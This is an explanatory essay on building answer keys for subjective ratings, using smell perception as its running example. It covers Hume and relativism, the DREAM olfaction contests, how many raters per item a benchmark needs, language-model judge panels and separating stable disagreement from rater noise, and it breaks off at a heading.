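In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume argues that the standard of taste is the verdict good judges agree on. These judges have good sense, fine perception, practice, experience in comparing things, and freedom from prejudice. Hume considers the common opinion that every feeling is right because a feeling doesn't represent anything in the object. He thinks people don't really believe this, since they would laugh at anyone who ranked a minor poet as Milton's equal.

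Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Onlookers laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The key shows that the men could taste what was there, but not that the wine was good. The story therefore supports using a set of correct answers to score descriptions more than it supports using one to score judgments of liking.

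On Hume's view, an answer key can exist wherever qualified judges agree, but he accepts that they won't always. A person may prefer one poet at twenty and another at fifty. Hume calls such preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and says no standard can decide between them. His theory also requires a way to tell good judges from bad ones. He dismisses the palate of a man with a fever, and someone who can't smell androstenone at all seems equally unqualified to judge it. But it would be odd to call most East Asians unfit to judge the smell of violets. In 2002, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked why someone who enjoys things the ideal critics dislike should care what those critics enjoy, a question that also applies when a shop recommends a perfume.

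Max Kölbel's paper "Faultless Disagreement" (2004) begins with cases in which one person believes something, another believes the opposite, and neither has made a mistake. Suppose Ann believes that androstenone smells pleasant and Ben believes that it doesn't. There is a simple argument that one of them must be at fault:

1. If androstenone smells pleasant, what Ben believes is untrue. If it doesn't, what Ann believes is untrue.
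2. So one of them believes something untrue.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.

Kölbel avoids the conclusion by making truth relative to a perspective. On his view, people are mistaken when they believe something that is untrue from their own perspective, and neither Ann nor Ben does that.

Other relativists work out the details differently. In 2005 the linguist Peter Lasersohn proposed that a sentence such as "this is tasty" expresses the same content whoever says it, but is true or false only relative to a judge, who is usually the speaker. John MacFarlane, in *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), makes truth depend on the tastes of whoever is assessing the claim, who may be someone else or the speaker years later. If a child says fish fingers are tasty and grows up to dislike them, the adult can say the child was wrong. MacFarlane's version explains why Ann and Ben really disagree,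 because each one's claim is false by the other's standards. It also means that nobody can find both claims true from one standpoint.

Contextualists think all this is unnecessary. For them, "it smells pleasant" is short for something like "it smells pleasant to me", so Ann and Ben can both be right in the ordinary sense. The usual objection is that they would then not be disagreeing, yet it is natural for Ben to reply "No, it doesn't", which would be a strange answer to "I like it". The main contextualist reply, developed by Timothy Sundell in 2011, is that people can disagree without contradicting each other. Ann and Ben may have conflicting attitudes or be arguing about whose standard to use, as they would if choosing one air freshener for a shared office.

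A benchmark's answer key needs a column recording who gave each rating, whether its builder accepts relativism or contextualism. A relativist would say that "Is it pleasant?" has no answer until someone supplies a judge, and a contextualist would say that the question is incomplete until someone specifies for whom. On Hume's view, the key should instead record each rater's qualifications, and the builder needs a reason to think those qualifications matter.

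On any of these views, the question "What was the average rating among these 49 people?" has a correct answer, even if pleasantness is entirely relative, because it is a question about people. Problems arise when a researcher calls that average the pleasantness of the molecule and then counts a person who disagrees as wrong.

### Several answer keys from one set of ratings

A contest about smell shows how much the choice of target affects the scores. *Predicting human olfactory perception from chemical features of odor molecules* (Keller, Gerkin and colleagues, 2017) describes the results. DREAM, which runs open scientific competitions, gave 22 teams ratings that Keller and Vosshall had collected from 49 people, and asked the teams to predict how other molecules would smell. The ratings covered 476 molecules, each with 4,884 computed chemical features. Teams could learn from 338 molecules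 and, late in the contest, from another 69. The organisers kept the last 69 hidden for the final test.

Each of the 49 people had rated every molecule for intensity, pleasantness, and how well 19 words such as "garlic" and "musky" fitted it. One task in DREAM Challenges was to predict each person's ratings, and the other was to predict the group's average and standard deviation for each molecule. The correlations between the predictions and the hidden ratings were as follows.

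| What people rated | Correlation with individuals | Correlation with the group average |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Pleasantness | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| The 19 words (average) | 0.21 | 0.55 |

For individuals, the organisers calculated a correlation across the 69 molecules for each person and averaged the 49 results. For the group, they averaged the people's ratings and then calculated one correlation. The higher group figures don't show that the group models were better, because averaging removes most of the individual variation and makes the ratings easier to predict. Suppose 40% of the variation in ratings is shared and 60% belongs to individuals, roughly the split that Arshamian and colleagues found for rankings. If a model predicts the shared part perfectly and none of the individual part, the same predictions will have a correlation of about 0.63 with each individual's ratings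 and over 0.98 with the average of 49 people's ratings.

The 0.71 for pleasantness measures how well a model can rank new molecules by their average appeal, not how often a customer would agree with the ranking. The 0.41 is closer to a measure of individual agreement, but only for these 49 people, each of whom had already rated some 400 other molecules. Few companies know that much about their customers. Keller and colleagues showed that the group predictions carry over to new people. Models trained on 25 of the raters predicted the average of the other 24, and a model trained on all 49 predicted the average ratings of 403 other volunteers. Whether the individual scores are close to the best possible, as Keller and colleagues claim, depends on how consistently people rate.

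A good score for individuals may also owe little to knowledge of them. Li and colleagues' team won that task with a separate model for each of the 1,029 combinations of person and attribute. They trained each model on a mixture:

target = α × (the person's rating) + (1 − α) × (the group's average).

The best value of α was 0.2, so a person's rating of 100 for "garlic" would count as 52 if the average for that molecule was 40. Predictions of the 19 words were worst when the team used only the person's own ratings. Individual ratings are noisy, so it makes sense to give the average more weight. But a seller of personalised recommendations would want to know how much worse the model does if it gives everyone the same answer, and they can't work that out from the 0.41 alone. The team came second in the group task, so the best entry depended on the target even within one contest.

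Prediction accuracy also varied by word. "Garlic" and "spices" were among the best predicted, and "musky", "chemical" and "urinous" were among the worst. The result for "spices" was contrary to what Keller and Vosshall had expected. They thought only words with an unambiguous reference smell would be predictable, and had given "garlic" as an example of a specific word and "spices" as an example of a vague one. A single figure for all 19 words is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can predict the few words that a particular user needs.

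The standard deviation is a different target again, because it measures how much people disagree about a molecule. The paper's main text doesn't report how well the teams predicted it, but the scoring rule permits a rough estimate. As Cokelaer, Bansal and colleagues (2016), in *DREAMTools*, explain, the final score for the group task was the average of six numbers, three for the averages and three for the standard deviations. Each number is essentially a correlation divided by the typical size of the correlations that random guessing produces. The winner's score was 8.87, so the six numbers add up to about 53.2. Cokelaer's scoring code lists the divisors. With these, the correlations of 0.78, 0.71 and 0.55 account for 32.9, assuming that they are the winner's, and the standard deviations must supply the other 20.3. If the correlation *r* was the same for all three,

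20.3 ≈ r/0.1195 + r/0.1149 + r/0.0281, which gives r ≈ 0.39.

This is only a guide. The 19 words account for about two-thirds of the weight in the sum, so the estimate reveals little about disagreement over pleasantness. Even a correlation of 0.4 needn't mean that a model has learned what people disagree about, because a model that predicts averages well can predict some of the disagreement from them. On a scale from 0 to 100, if the average for "garlic" is 2, nearly everyone must have answered close to 0, and the standard deviation can't exceed 14. If the average is 50, the standard deviation can be as high as 50.

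DREAM has since changed its target. For its 2025 contest on odorant mixtures, it collected ratings of more than 650 mixtures from at least 15 trained panellists, who rated everything twice. In a forum reply that appears to concern this contest, the organiser Pablo Meyer said the data included intensity and pleasantness but that neither counted towards the score. He didn't connect this with the trained panel, though the decision fits sensory science's usual rule. A winning model would predict well how trained people describe a mixture, but its score would give a perfume company no evidence about what customers will buy.

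### Matching the target to the use

| Use | Target | Data needed | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that activate a receptor | The measured response of a specified version of the receptor | Cell tests at several concentrations | Treating people's descriptions as evidence of what the receptor detects |
| Describe a smell consistently | A trained panel's average for each word | Repeated ratings from a panel with agreed words and reference samples | Assuming that the public smells or likes the same things |
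| Estimate how many buyers would like a product | The spread of liking among likely buyers | One rating each from a large, representative sample, with every answer kept | Reporting only the average |
| Recommend a product to one customer | That customer's own rating | The customer's ratings of many other smells | Predicting the average for everyone and calling it personal |

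## Choosing raters, items and repeat ratings

Suppose the perfume company can pay for 1,500 ratings. It could ask one person about each of 1,500 odours, ask 15 people about each of 100 odours, or ask 15 people about each of 50 odours and invite them back to rate all 50 again. Using more odours makes a model's score depend less on which odours the company chose. Each odour's average and spread depend less on who smelled it when more people rate it. Repeat ratings show how much each person's ratings of the same odour vary.

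Repeats are a poor way to make an average more precise. Suppose people's lasting opinions of an odour have a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and one person's answers vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 15. If K people each rate the odour r times, the typical error of their average is

√(20²/K + 15²/(K × r)).

Twelve people rating once each give an error of 7.2 points, six people rating twice give 9.2, and one person rating twelve times gives 20.5, because repeat ratings from one person don't show what other people think. Repeats are still needed to measure how much of the combined spread of 25 points is stable disagreement. A study can limit the number of extra ratings by repeating only some items, as Keller and Vosshall did with 20 molecules.

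### Google's simulation of raters per item

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used a simulation in *Forest vs Tree* to study the choice between more items and more raters. Korn and Welty (2026) presented the results for Google Research in *Building better AI benchmarks*.

For each item, the simulator draws the shares of people who would give each answer, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". It then draws the answers of K raters from those shares. Model A also gives K answers from the same shares, so it imitates people as well as any model could. Model B's answers come from

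(1 − ε) × people's shares + ε × random shares,

so B is worse than A by an amount that the researchers control. They ran each setting 1,000 times to see how reliably the scores revealed that A was better, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and between 1 and 500 raters per item.

The shares come from four real datasets. The Toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and a pool of 17,280 raters. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and D3code has 4,554 texts that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The Jobs dataset has 2,000 tweets about work, with five raters for each.

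In this study, accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation adds up the differences between the raters' and the model's shares for each possible answer. If 70% of the raters' answers and 50% of the model's are "toxic", the shares for "toxic" and "not toxic" each differ by 0.2, so the item scores 0.4, where 0 is perfect. The table gives the smallest budget that separated the two models at the usual level of statistical significance when ε was 0.3 and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

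| Data behind the simulation | Accuracy: ratings needed | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: ratings needed | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2 answers) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (3 answers) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (2 answers) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 (5 answers) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 (12 answers) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

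When the metric is accuracy, it is usually better to have more items than more raters per item, because extra raters help the worse model too. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, B's noise might lower the share of its answers that are "toxic" to 60%, but that is still its most common answer. With enough answers per item, both models match the majority on most comments, and A loses its lead. Using more raters per comment on a fixed budget also means rating fewer comments, so luck affects the result more. The last row is an exception, probably because it takes many raters to find the most common of 12 answers.

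Total variation can detect the drop from 70% to 60% only if there are enough raters to measure the split. The share who say "toxic" is typically off from the true 70% by about 20 points with five raters and about 5 points with 100.

Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. They also conclude that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the ratio of items to raters per item suits the metric. An earlier simulation, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible.

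The advice to use more than ten raters per item is too simple, though. *Forest vs Tree* gives an example with a budget of 2,500 ratings, using shares based on the Toxicity data. On accuracy, A beat B in 86% of runs with one rater per item, 70% with five and 41% with 100. (The last figure counts only outright wins, and with 25 items many runs probably ended in a tie.) On total variation, A won 86% of runs with one rater, 77% with ten, 82% with 100 and 87% with 250. Ten raters were among the worst choices on that metric, and one was almost as good as 250. The paper labels the amount of noise in this example inconsistently, so the pattern is more useful than the exact percentages.

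One rater does well here because, with one answer each from the rater and the model, total variation just counts mismatches, as accuracy does. Counting mismatches can identify a model whose answers are noisier, but it can also reward a model that ignores minority answers. On the 70–30 comment, a model that reproduces the split by saying "toxic" 70% of the time matches a random rater in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always says "toxic" matches in 70%. Pandita and colleagues didn't simulate a model that always gives the majority's answer. They also note that they haven't checked their recommendations on newly collected ratings, which would have cost more than their laboratory could afford.

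### When one rating per item is best

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that the best way to find the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers is to spend the labeling budget on as many items as possible, with one label each. This seems to contradict the advice to use more raters.

The proof assumes that each item has a correct label, which can simply be the answer that most of the rater population would give. A randomly chosen rater must give that label more than half the time, and the raters' errors must be independent. The label errors must not systematically favour the worse classifier. The proof covers only sufficiently large budgets, but a numerical search over billions of smaller cases found no exception.

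Using three raters per item instead of one makes each label more reliable, but the same number of ratings then covers only a third as many items. The effect of luck shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of items, so three raters would have to raise the better model's average lead per item by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, to make up for the lost items. Dorner and Hardt calculate that the factor is never more than 1.5. This argument is simplified, and the full proof needs more exact estimates of how often luck reverses the result.

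Their formula can be applied to the perfume company's 1,500 ratings. Suppose raters say whether each odour is pleasant, the target is the majority's answer, and each rater has an 80% chance of giving it. One model is right about 85% of odours and the other about 80%, and they make their mistakes independently. If one person rates each odour, the chances that only one of the models matches that person's answer are

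better model only: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.16

worse model only: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.13.

With one rater per odour, who is right 80% of the time, 1,500 ratings cover 1,500 odours. The better model should match the ratings on about 45 more odours than the other model, with a standard deviation of about 21, so it wins roughly 98% of the time. With three raters per odour, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but 1,500 ratings cover only 500 odours. The expected lead falls to 20, with a standard deviation of 12, and the better model wins about 95% of the time.

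| Raters per odour | Odours | Chance that the better model wins | Typical error in the share who find one odour pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 98% | 40 points |
| 3 | 500 | 95% | 23 points |
| 5 | 300 | 92% | 18 points |
| 15 | 100 | 80% | 10 points |

The marketing department needs the last column. Using one rater per odour is best for choosing between the two models but useless for estimating how many buyers would like a given scent.

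The theorem therefore fits the simulation's results for accuracy but doesn't apply to its results for total variation. Once the majority's answer counts as correct, a minority's ratings are errors, even if those raters would give them again. Dorner and Hardt agree that several labels per item help researchers understand disagreement, and recommend collecting them for a small sample when designing a benchmark. *Forest vs Tree* also tests questions with more than two answers, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once gave more stable rankings of machine translation systems than rating half as many documents twice.

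Dorner and Hardt also assume that new items cost nothing. That is nearly true of social media comments but not of smells, because someone has to buy, dilute and check every new odorant. Suppose preparing an odour costs as much as ten ratings. The same budget then pays for either 136 odours with one rater each or 100 with five raters each. By the same formula, the better model scores higher about 72% of the time with one rater and 77% with five.

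### Whom to recruit

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that if users need to agree with a model's decisions, the raters should represent those users. Researchers therefore need to define the population, such as adults in Japan who buy perfume, and recruit a sample of it. The first people to answer an advertisement may not be typical of that population, and recruiting more people the same way doesn't fix the problem.

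The number of raters also affects whether a sample includes small groups at all. In East Asia, about 5% of people have two weak copies of the androstenone receptor gene. A random sample of 12 people there has a 54% chance of including none of them, and testing more odours on the same 12 people doesn't change that. A sample needs 59 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Researchers must also decide whether the same people should rate everything. In a crossed design, every rater judges every item. This makes comparisons between items fairer, because a harsh rater lowers the scores of all the items, not just some of them. It also provides the many ratings per person that person-level scoring needs. Crossed designs are rare among AI datasets, but DICES has one, in which all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations.

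When the same people rate many items, each person's habits affect the whole dataset, and adding items doesn't average them out. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to measure this effect. Earlier simulations had treated each item's raters as new people, but in the Toxicity dataset the same people rated comments in batches of 20. When the researchers took the batches into account, the smallest number of ratings that could separate two models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for a metric that uses the full distribution of ratings. Ignoring who gave which rating can therefore make a benchmark look much more reliable than it is. Many public datasets leave out the identifiers needed to check this, although an anonymous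 number for each rater would be enough.

A partly crossed design is a reasonable compromise. All raters rate a common set of odours, which reveals their individual rating habits. The researcher then divides the remaining odours among the raters at random.

Training raters can cause problems even with a well-chosen sample. Kraus and Kroll retell a case in which researchers at UCLA wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their raters agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have grouped the two together. The raters' agreement showed that they had learned the rules, and a model that matched their labels would have learned the rules too.

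Kraus and Kroll recommend training raters with clear instructions and practice rounds, and running a small pilot study to check whether better instructions would remove each disagreement. If two raters disagree because one of them thought 100 meant "unpleasant", the instructions need fixing. But if one smells vanilla and the other smells urine, an instruction that makes them agree would destroy the information the study was meant to collect. Preserving such disagreements matters less when the target is a trained panel's description, as in tests of the Principal Odor Map, an AI model that predicts smells from molecular structure.

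Screening raters can distort the sample. Many studies include check questions and drop people who answer them wrongly. This works when the question has a factual answer, such as "Which of these two vials is empty?" But if the answer counted as correct is the majority's opinion, the check removes the people who disagree. Asking raters to rate some items twice is a better test, because a rater who gives the same unusual answer both times is probably not answering at random.

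### Can AI models stand in for raters?

Human ratings are expensive, so many researchers now use language models to judge other models' answers. They often combine several models into a panel, hoping that the models' disagreements will resemble people's.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested that hope with 32 models from ten developers, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three language tasks, for which 100 people had already labelled every item. Two tasks asked whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and the third asked which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations. For each item, the researchers compared the share of models that chose each label with the share of people who chose it, and added up the squared differences. They then calculated how many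 randomly chosen people would have come equally close to the full group's split:

equivalent number of people = J / E.

Here E is the panel's average error, and J is the average error expected from one random person's label. J is the average of 1 − Σ*h*² over the items, where *h* is the share of people who chose each label.

By this measure, the 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three language tasks. A different panel of 32 models was worth 1.5 people on 1,000 online comments rated for toxicity by people. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth a projected 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three language tasks.

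The numbers are low partly because models that are good at finding the majority's answer reproduce a split poorly. Suppose people divide 60%, 30% and 10% among three labels. One random person's label has an expected error of 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. If every model chooses the most popular label, the panel's error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The panel is then worth 0.54/0.26, or about two people, however many models it has.

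The models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this by comparing nine models' answers with a single correct label per item. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth fewer than three. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. About half of these shared mistakes came from seeing contradictions where there were none. A model that makes the same mistakes would look better than it is if this panel scored it.

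A more varied panel helps somewhat. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with less accurate models that made different errors. This brought the panel's split closer to people's, raised its equivalent number of people by 11% to 33%, and made its majority vote slightly more accurate. They chose and tested these panels on the same items, though, so the gains could be smaller on new items.

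Their result applies to counting models' votes, where each model gave one label. Models might do better if asked to estimate how people would divide, but checking those estimates would still require many human ratings per item. The case for human raters is even stronger for smells, because a language model has never smelled anything and can only draw on what people have written.

The usual way of choosing an AI judge can select a worse one when items have several defensible ratings. Researchers normally ask people to choose one answer per item, combine their choices into a single label, and pick the judge that matches these labels most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compared this method with asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual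 method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with the fuller ratings.

Suppose 100 people consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable labels for a comment, but 80 of them choose "toxic" when forced to pick one. One AI judge also marks both labels as reasonable but chooses "not toxic" when forced to pick one. Another marks only "toxic" as reasonable. The usual check scores the second judge higher, even though the first agrees with all 100 people that both labels are reasonable. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, points out that a "maybe" option can solve this problem for yes-or-no questions, as long as the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

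The same change helps with human ratings. When raters split evenly between "toxic" and "not toxic", it shows whether the comment is ambiguous or the raters form two groups that each reject the other's answer.

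## Separating stable disagreement from rater noise

Suppose the perfume company had 15 people rate 50 odours twice. On the first visit, Ann rated β-ionone 70 out of 100 and Ben rated it 30. If they give 68 and 33 on the second visit, they probably perceive the smell differently. If they give 45 and 55, most of the gap on the first visit was chance. The company can't tell which explanation is right from the first visit alone.

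### The parts of a rating

A simple model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = item mean + rater's general tendency + rater's stable view of this item + noise.

Suppose people rate β-ionone 50 on average, Ann rates everything about 5 points higher than other people, and her particular liking for β-ionone adds another 14. Her ratings of it will centre on about 69, and noise will push each one up or down a little.

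When each person rates each odour once, the company can estimate the item mean from everyone's ratings of β-ionone, and Ann's general tendency from her ratings of all 50 odours. Together they predict a rating of 55. Ann gave 70, and the extra 15 points could be a stable view of 14 plus noise of 1, or no stable view and noise of 15. Recruiting more people or adding more odours doesn't separate the two, because each new rating has its own unknown stable view and noise. For this reason, Arshamian and colleagues could not divide their 54% individual part into stable views and noise.

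A repeat rating solves the problem because the item mean, the general tendency and the stable view are the same both times:

first rating − second rating = first noise − second noise.

If the noise in a person's first and second ratings is independent, the differences between the two ratings have twice the variance of the noise. Suppose that, after subtracting general tendencies, people's ratings of an odour have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the differences between their first and second ratings have a standard deviation of 21.2. The noise then has a standard deviation of 21.2/√2 = 15 points. Stable views account for the remaining variance, 25² − 15² = 400, which is 64% of the variance between raters and corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 points.

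The model simplifies the one by Chew and colleagues by leaving out their separate term for an item's ambiguity. An ambiguous item produces more noise if each rater wavers between interpretations, and more stable disagreement if raters settle on different interpretations.

Chew and colleagues warn that a study with few raters or few repeats can confuse these components, and their own example shows the problem. They analysed the sentence pairs that four raters had labelled and later reviewed without names attached. How often raters rejected their own labels depended heavily on the rater and hardly at all on the sentence pair. Chew and colleagues take this, along with other results, as a sign that lasting differences between raters matter more here than difficult items. But a rater who rejects many of their own labels may be careless when labelling or strict when reviewing, and both are general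 tendencies. The analysis also showed that certain raters were especially likely to accept certain others' labels, but it included each rater's reviews of their own labels, so part of this pattern may come from people agreeing with themselves.

### Repeat ratings from 391 New Yorkers

Smell studies can provide more repeats. *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population* (Keller, Hempstead and colleagues, 2012) analysed ratings by 391 people in New York. Each person used seven-point scales to rate the intensity and pleasantness of 66 odours, at a low and a high concentration, on two visits about a week apart.

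For intensity, the median correlation between the same person's ratings on the two visits was 0.66. Between different people it was 0.36. These correlations are calculated across odours, so general tendencies don't affect them. If the remaining variation adds up to 1, the model gives

same person: shared part + stable disagreement = 0.66

different people: shared part = 0.36.

By this reckoning, 36% of the variation is shared, 30% is stable disagreement and the remaining 34% is noise.

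However, the 0.36 probably does not compare single ratings. Keller and colleagues say that, after examining how consistent individuals were, they averaged each person's two visits for the rest of their analysis, which includes this figure. Averaging two ratings halves the noise from 0.34 to 0.17, so

0.36 = shared part / (1 − 0.17), which gives a shared part of about 0.30.

The split is then about 30% shared, 36% stable disagreement and 34% noise. On either interpretation, people's stable disagreements about intensity are roughly as large as the agreed differences between odours.

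These percentages are approximate, since they come from medians of rank correlations, and they depend on the study's design. Including a weak and a strong version of each odour probably raised the shared part, because most people can tell which is stronger. The odours also came in the same order on every visit. If a faint smell always followed an overpowering one, it may have seemed fainter than it was on every visit, and this would count as agreement about the odour.

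People agreed much more about pleasantness, with a median correlation of 0.68 between different people. If this figure also compares two-visit averages, people share between 52% (if all the rest is noise) and 68% (if there is no noise) of the variation in a single pleasantness rating. Narrowing this range requires the correlation between each person's own ratings on the two visits. People disagreed most about floral odours, and ratings of the strong jasmine sample had a standard deviation of 1.80 points on the seven-point scale. A perfume company would therefore probably find more disagreement about its own products than the average for all 66 odours suggests.

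To see how long people's views last, Keller and colleagues invited back 56 of the participants more than a year later, who rated 15 of the samples twice on each of four visits. Two ratings of the same sample were as similar when made an average of 519 days apart as when made about 30 minutes apart. Keller and colleagues conclude that most of the noise comes from things that change within seconds or minutes, such as attention or how much of the odour reaches the nose, rather than from colds or hormones.

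The result also means the company could collect repeat ratings more cheaply, by presenting some odours again at the end of the same visit. And it suggests that participants were not just repeating remembered answers. If they had been, ratings 30 minutes apart should have agreed better than ratings a year apart.

An average over 56 people can still hide a few whose perception changed, like the volunteers in Dresden who learned to smell androstenone. Noise also differed between odours. For example, people rated the intensity of strong butyric acid less consistently than that of strong hexyl butyrate. A company that cares about a particular odour should therefore measure the noise for that odour.

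### The highest score a model could reach

Suppose a model predicts every person's stable view of every odour exactly. It still can't predict the noise in a new rating, so its correlation with new ratings will be below 1. The highest correlation it could reach is the noise ceiling. Taking the 36%, 30% and 34% shares for intensity, the prediction varies by 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66 and a new rating varies by 1. What they have in common is the whole of the prediction, so their correlation is

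0.66 / (√0.66 × √1) = √0.66 ≈ 0.81.

A model that gives everyone the same prediction can at best predict the shared part exactly, so its ceiling is √0.36 = 0.60, or about 0.55 if the shared part is 30%. The table uses the 36% figure and compares these ceilings with what people's actual ratings can predict.

| Used to predict one person's new intensity rating | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One rating by someone else | 0.36 |
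| The exact item mean | 0.60 |
| One earlier rating by the same person | 0.66 |
| The average of two earlier ratings by the same person | 0.72 |
| The person's exact stable view | 0.81 |

A model's correlation with a person's ratings can exceed the retest correlation, up to its square root. A repeat rating contains noise of its own, and a model's prediction need not. If the retest correlation is 0.66, even the average of two earlier ratings has an expected correlation of 0.72 with a new one, and the limit for a model is 0.81. In their 2017 paper on the DREAM contest, Keller and colleagues say that the retest correlation itself "provides an upper limit to any model", because no prediction should do better than a second trial with the same person and the same odour. The retest correlation does limit the share of variance that a model can explain, since 0.81² = 0.66.

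Keller and colleagues used the lower limit to argue that their model was close to the best possible. The 49 raters had smelled 20 of the molecules twice. For each of the 21 attributes, such as "garlic" or intensity, the researchers compared the model's correlation to the retest correlation. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.80, while they expected a slope of 1 from a perfect model. Only "burnt" differed significantly from its supposed limit, but with 20 molecules the test could easily have missed real differences.

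Suppose the ratings for a word have a retest correlation of 0.36, and a model reaches 80% of that, or 0.29. The highest correlation a model could reach with those ratings is √0.36 = 0.60, so this model is less than halfway there, even though 80% makes it look close to the limit. The retest correlation understates the ceiling most, proportionally, for the words that people rate least consistently. DREAM's models may have been good, but comparing them with the retest correlation doesn't show that they were nearly optimal.

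### Retest reliability in the odour-mixture challenge

In a later DREAM contest, 26 teams tried to predict how different two mixtures of molecules smell, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1. *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 46 hidden pairs. Thirty-four people had tested these pairs by sniffing three vials and picking the odd one out, with at least 136 trials per pair.

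The average of six teams' predictions correlated at 0.57 with the measured differences. A version that used only predicted descriptions of the molecules, such as "fruity", reached 0.61. To estimate the "performance ceiling", the researchers correlated the first half of the trials with the second half and got 0.69. They then had 16 people rate the similarity of 50 new pairs in two sessions at least a day apart. The average ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.74, and the best model reached 0.54.

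Satarifard and colleagues conclude that the models can still improve. They are right, but they underestimate how much. The 0.69 compares two halves of the data, each noisier than the full set of trials. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for this, gives the reliability of the full set:

2 × 0.69 / (1 + 0.69) ≈ 0.82.

The ceiling for a model scored against the full set is the square root of this, about 0.90. The model's 0.61 is therefore about two-thirds of the best possible score rather than almost nine-tenths. For the 50 new pairs, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.92 if the models are scored against the average of both sessions.

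A ceiling also depends on whether the same people supplied both halves of the data. If they did, their stable views appear in both halves and raise the correlation. The ceiling then applies to predicting these particular people's average, and a model of people in general may be unable to reach it. With the intensity shares from New York, the averages of two sessions with the same three people would correlate at 0.80, but those of two different groups of three would correlate at only 0.63. With 16 people the figures are 0.95 and 0.90, so the distinction matters most for small panels. In their figure captions, Satarifard and colleagues call the split-half comparison "within-subject" in one place and "across-subject" in others, so it is unclear which kind of ceiling they estimated.

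### When repeat ratings mislead

People can repeat a misunderstanding as reliably as they repeat an opinion. Someone who reads the scale backwards will give consistent ratings from one visit to the next, and those ratings will look like strong disagreement with everyone else.

Less obvious differences in how people use a scale can also look like stable disagreement. Suppose Ann rates three odours 10, 50 and 90, and Ben rates them 40, 50 and 60. They may have identical experiences, but Ben avoids the ends of the scale. Subtracting each person's average still leaves differences of 30 points on two of the odours, so an analysis of the raw ratings would count them as stable disagreement. A correlation would avoid this mistake because Ann's and Ben's ratings correlate perfectly, but it would also miss a real difference if Ben did find the odours more alike.

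Reference samples can reduce this problem. Before the main ratings, Keller, Hempstead and colleagues gave every participant six odours that covered the study's range of intensity and pleasantness, without saying that these were for practice. Asking people to explain their answers also helps, since an explanation can show that someone used the scale backwards.

Explanations don't always show whether a label reflects real disagreement or a mistake, however. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues had raters review the labels and explanations, the original rater or the other raters rejected 153 of the "neutral" labels, which mean that one sentence neither follows from the other nor contradicts it. In 92 of these cases, the other raters rejected the label but the original rater stood by it. These original raters may have had a defensible minority reading, or they may have consistently misunderstood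 the task. In either case, they would probably give the same label if asked again.

Memory causes a different error, because a remembered answer repeats the old noise. Suppose the true retest correlation is 0.66, but raters copy 30% of their earlier answers from memory. The measured correlation becomes

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.66 ≈ 0.76.

Noise then appears to account for 24% of the variation instead of 34%, and stable disagreement for 40% instead of 30%. The risk is greatest when raters see a text again in the same session.

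Waiting longer reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds or improve. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes a study of such learning, in which people identified social influence techniques in the same texts before and after a larger labelling task. If the labelling improves their judgment, the simple model will count the resulting changes in their answers as noise. One sign of learning is that many raters change their answers in the same direction, whereas independent noise should mostly cancel out.

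### Removing noise from yes-or-no labels

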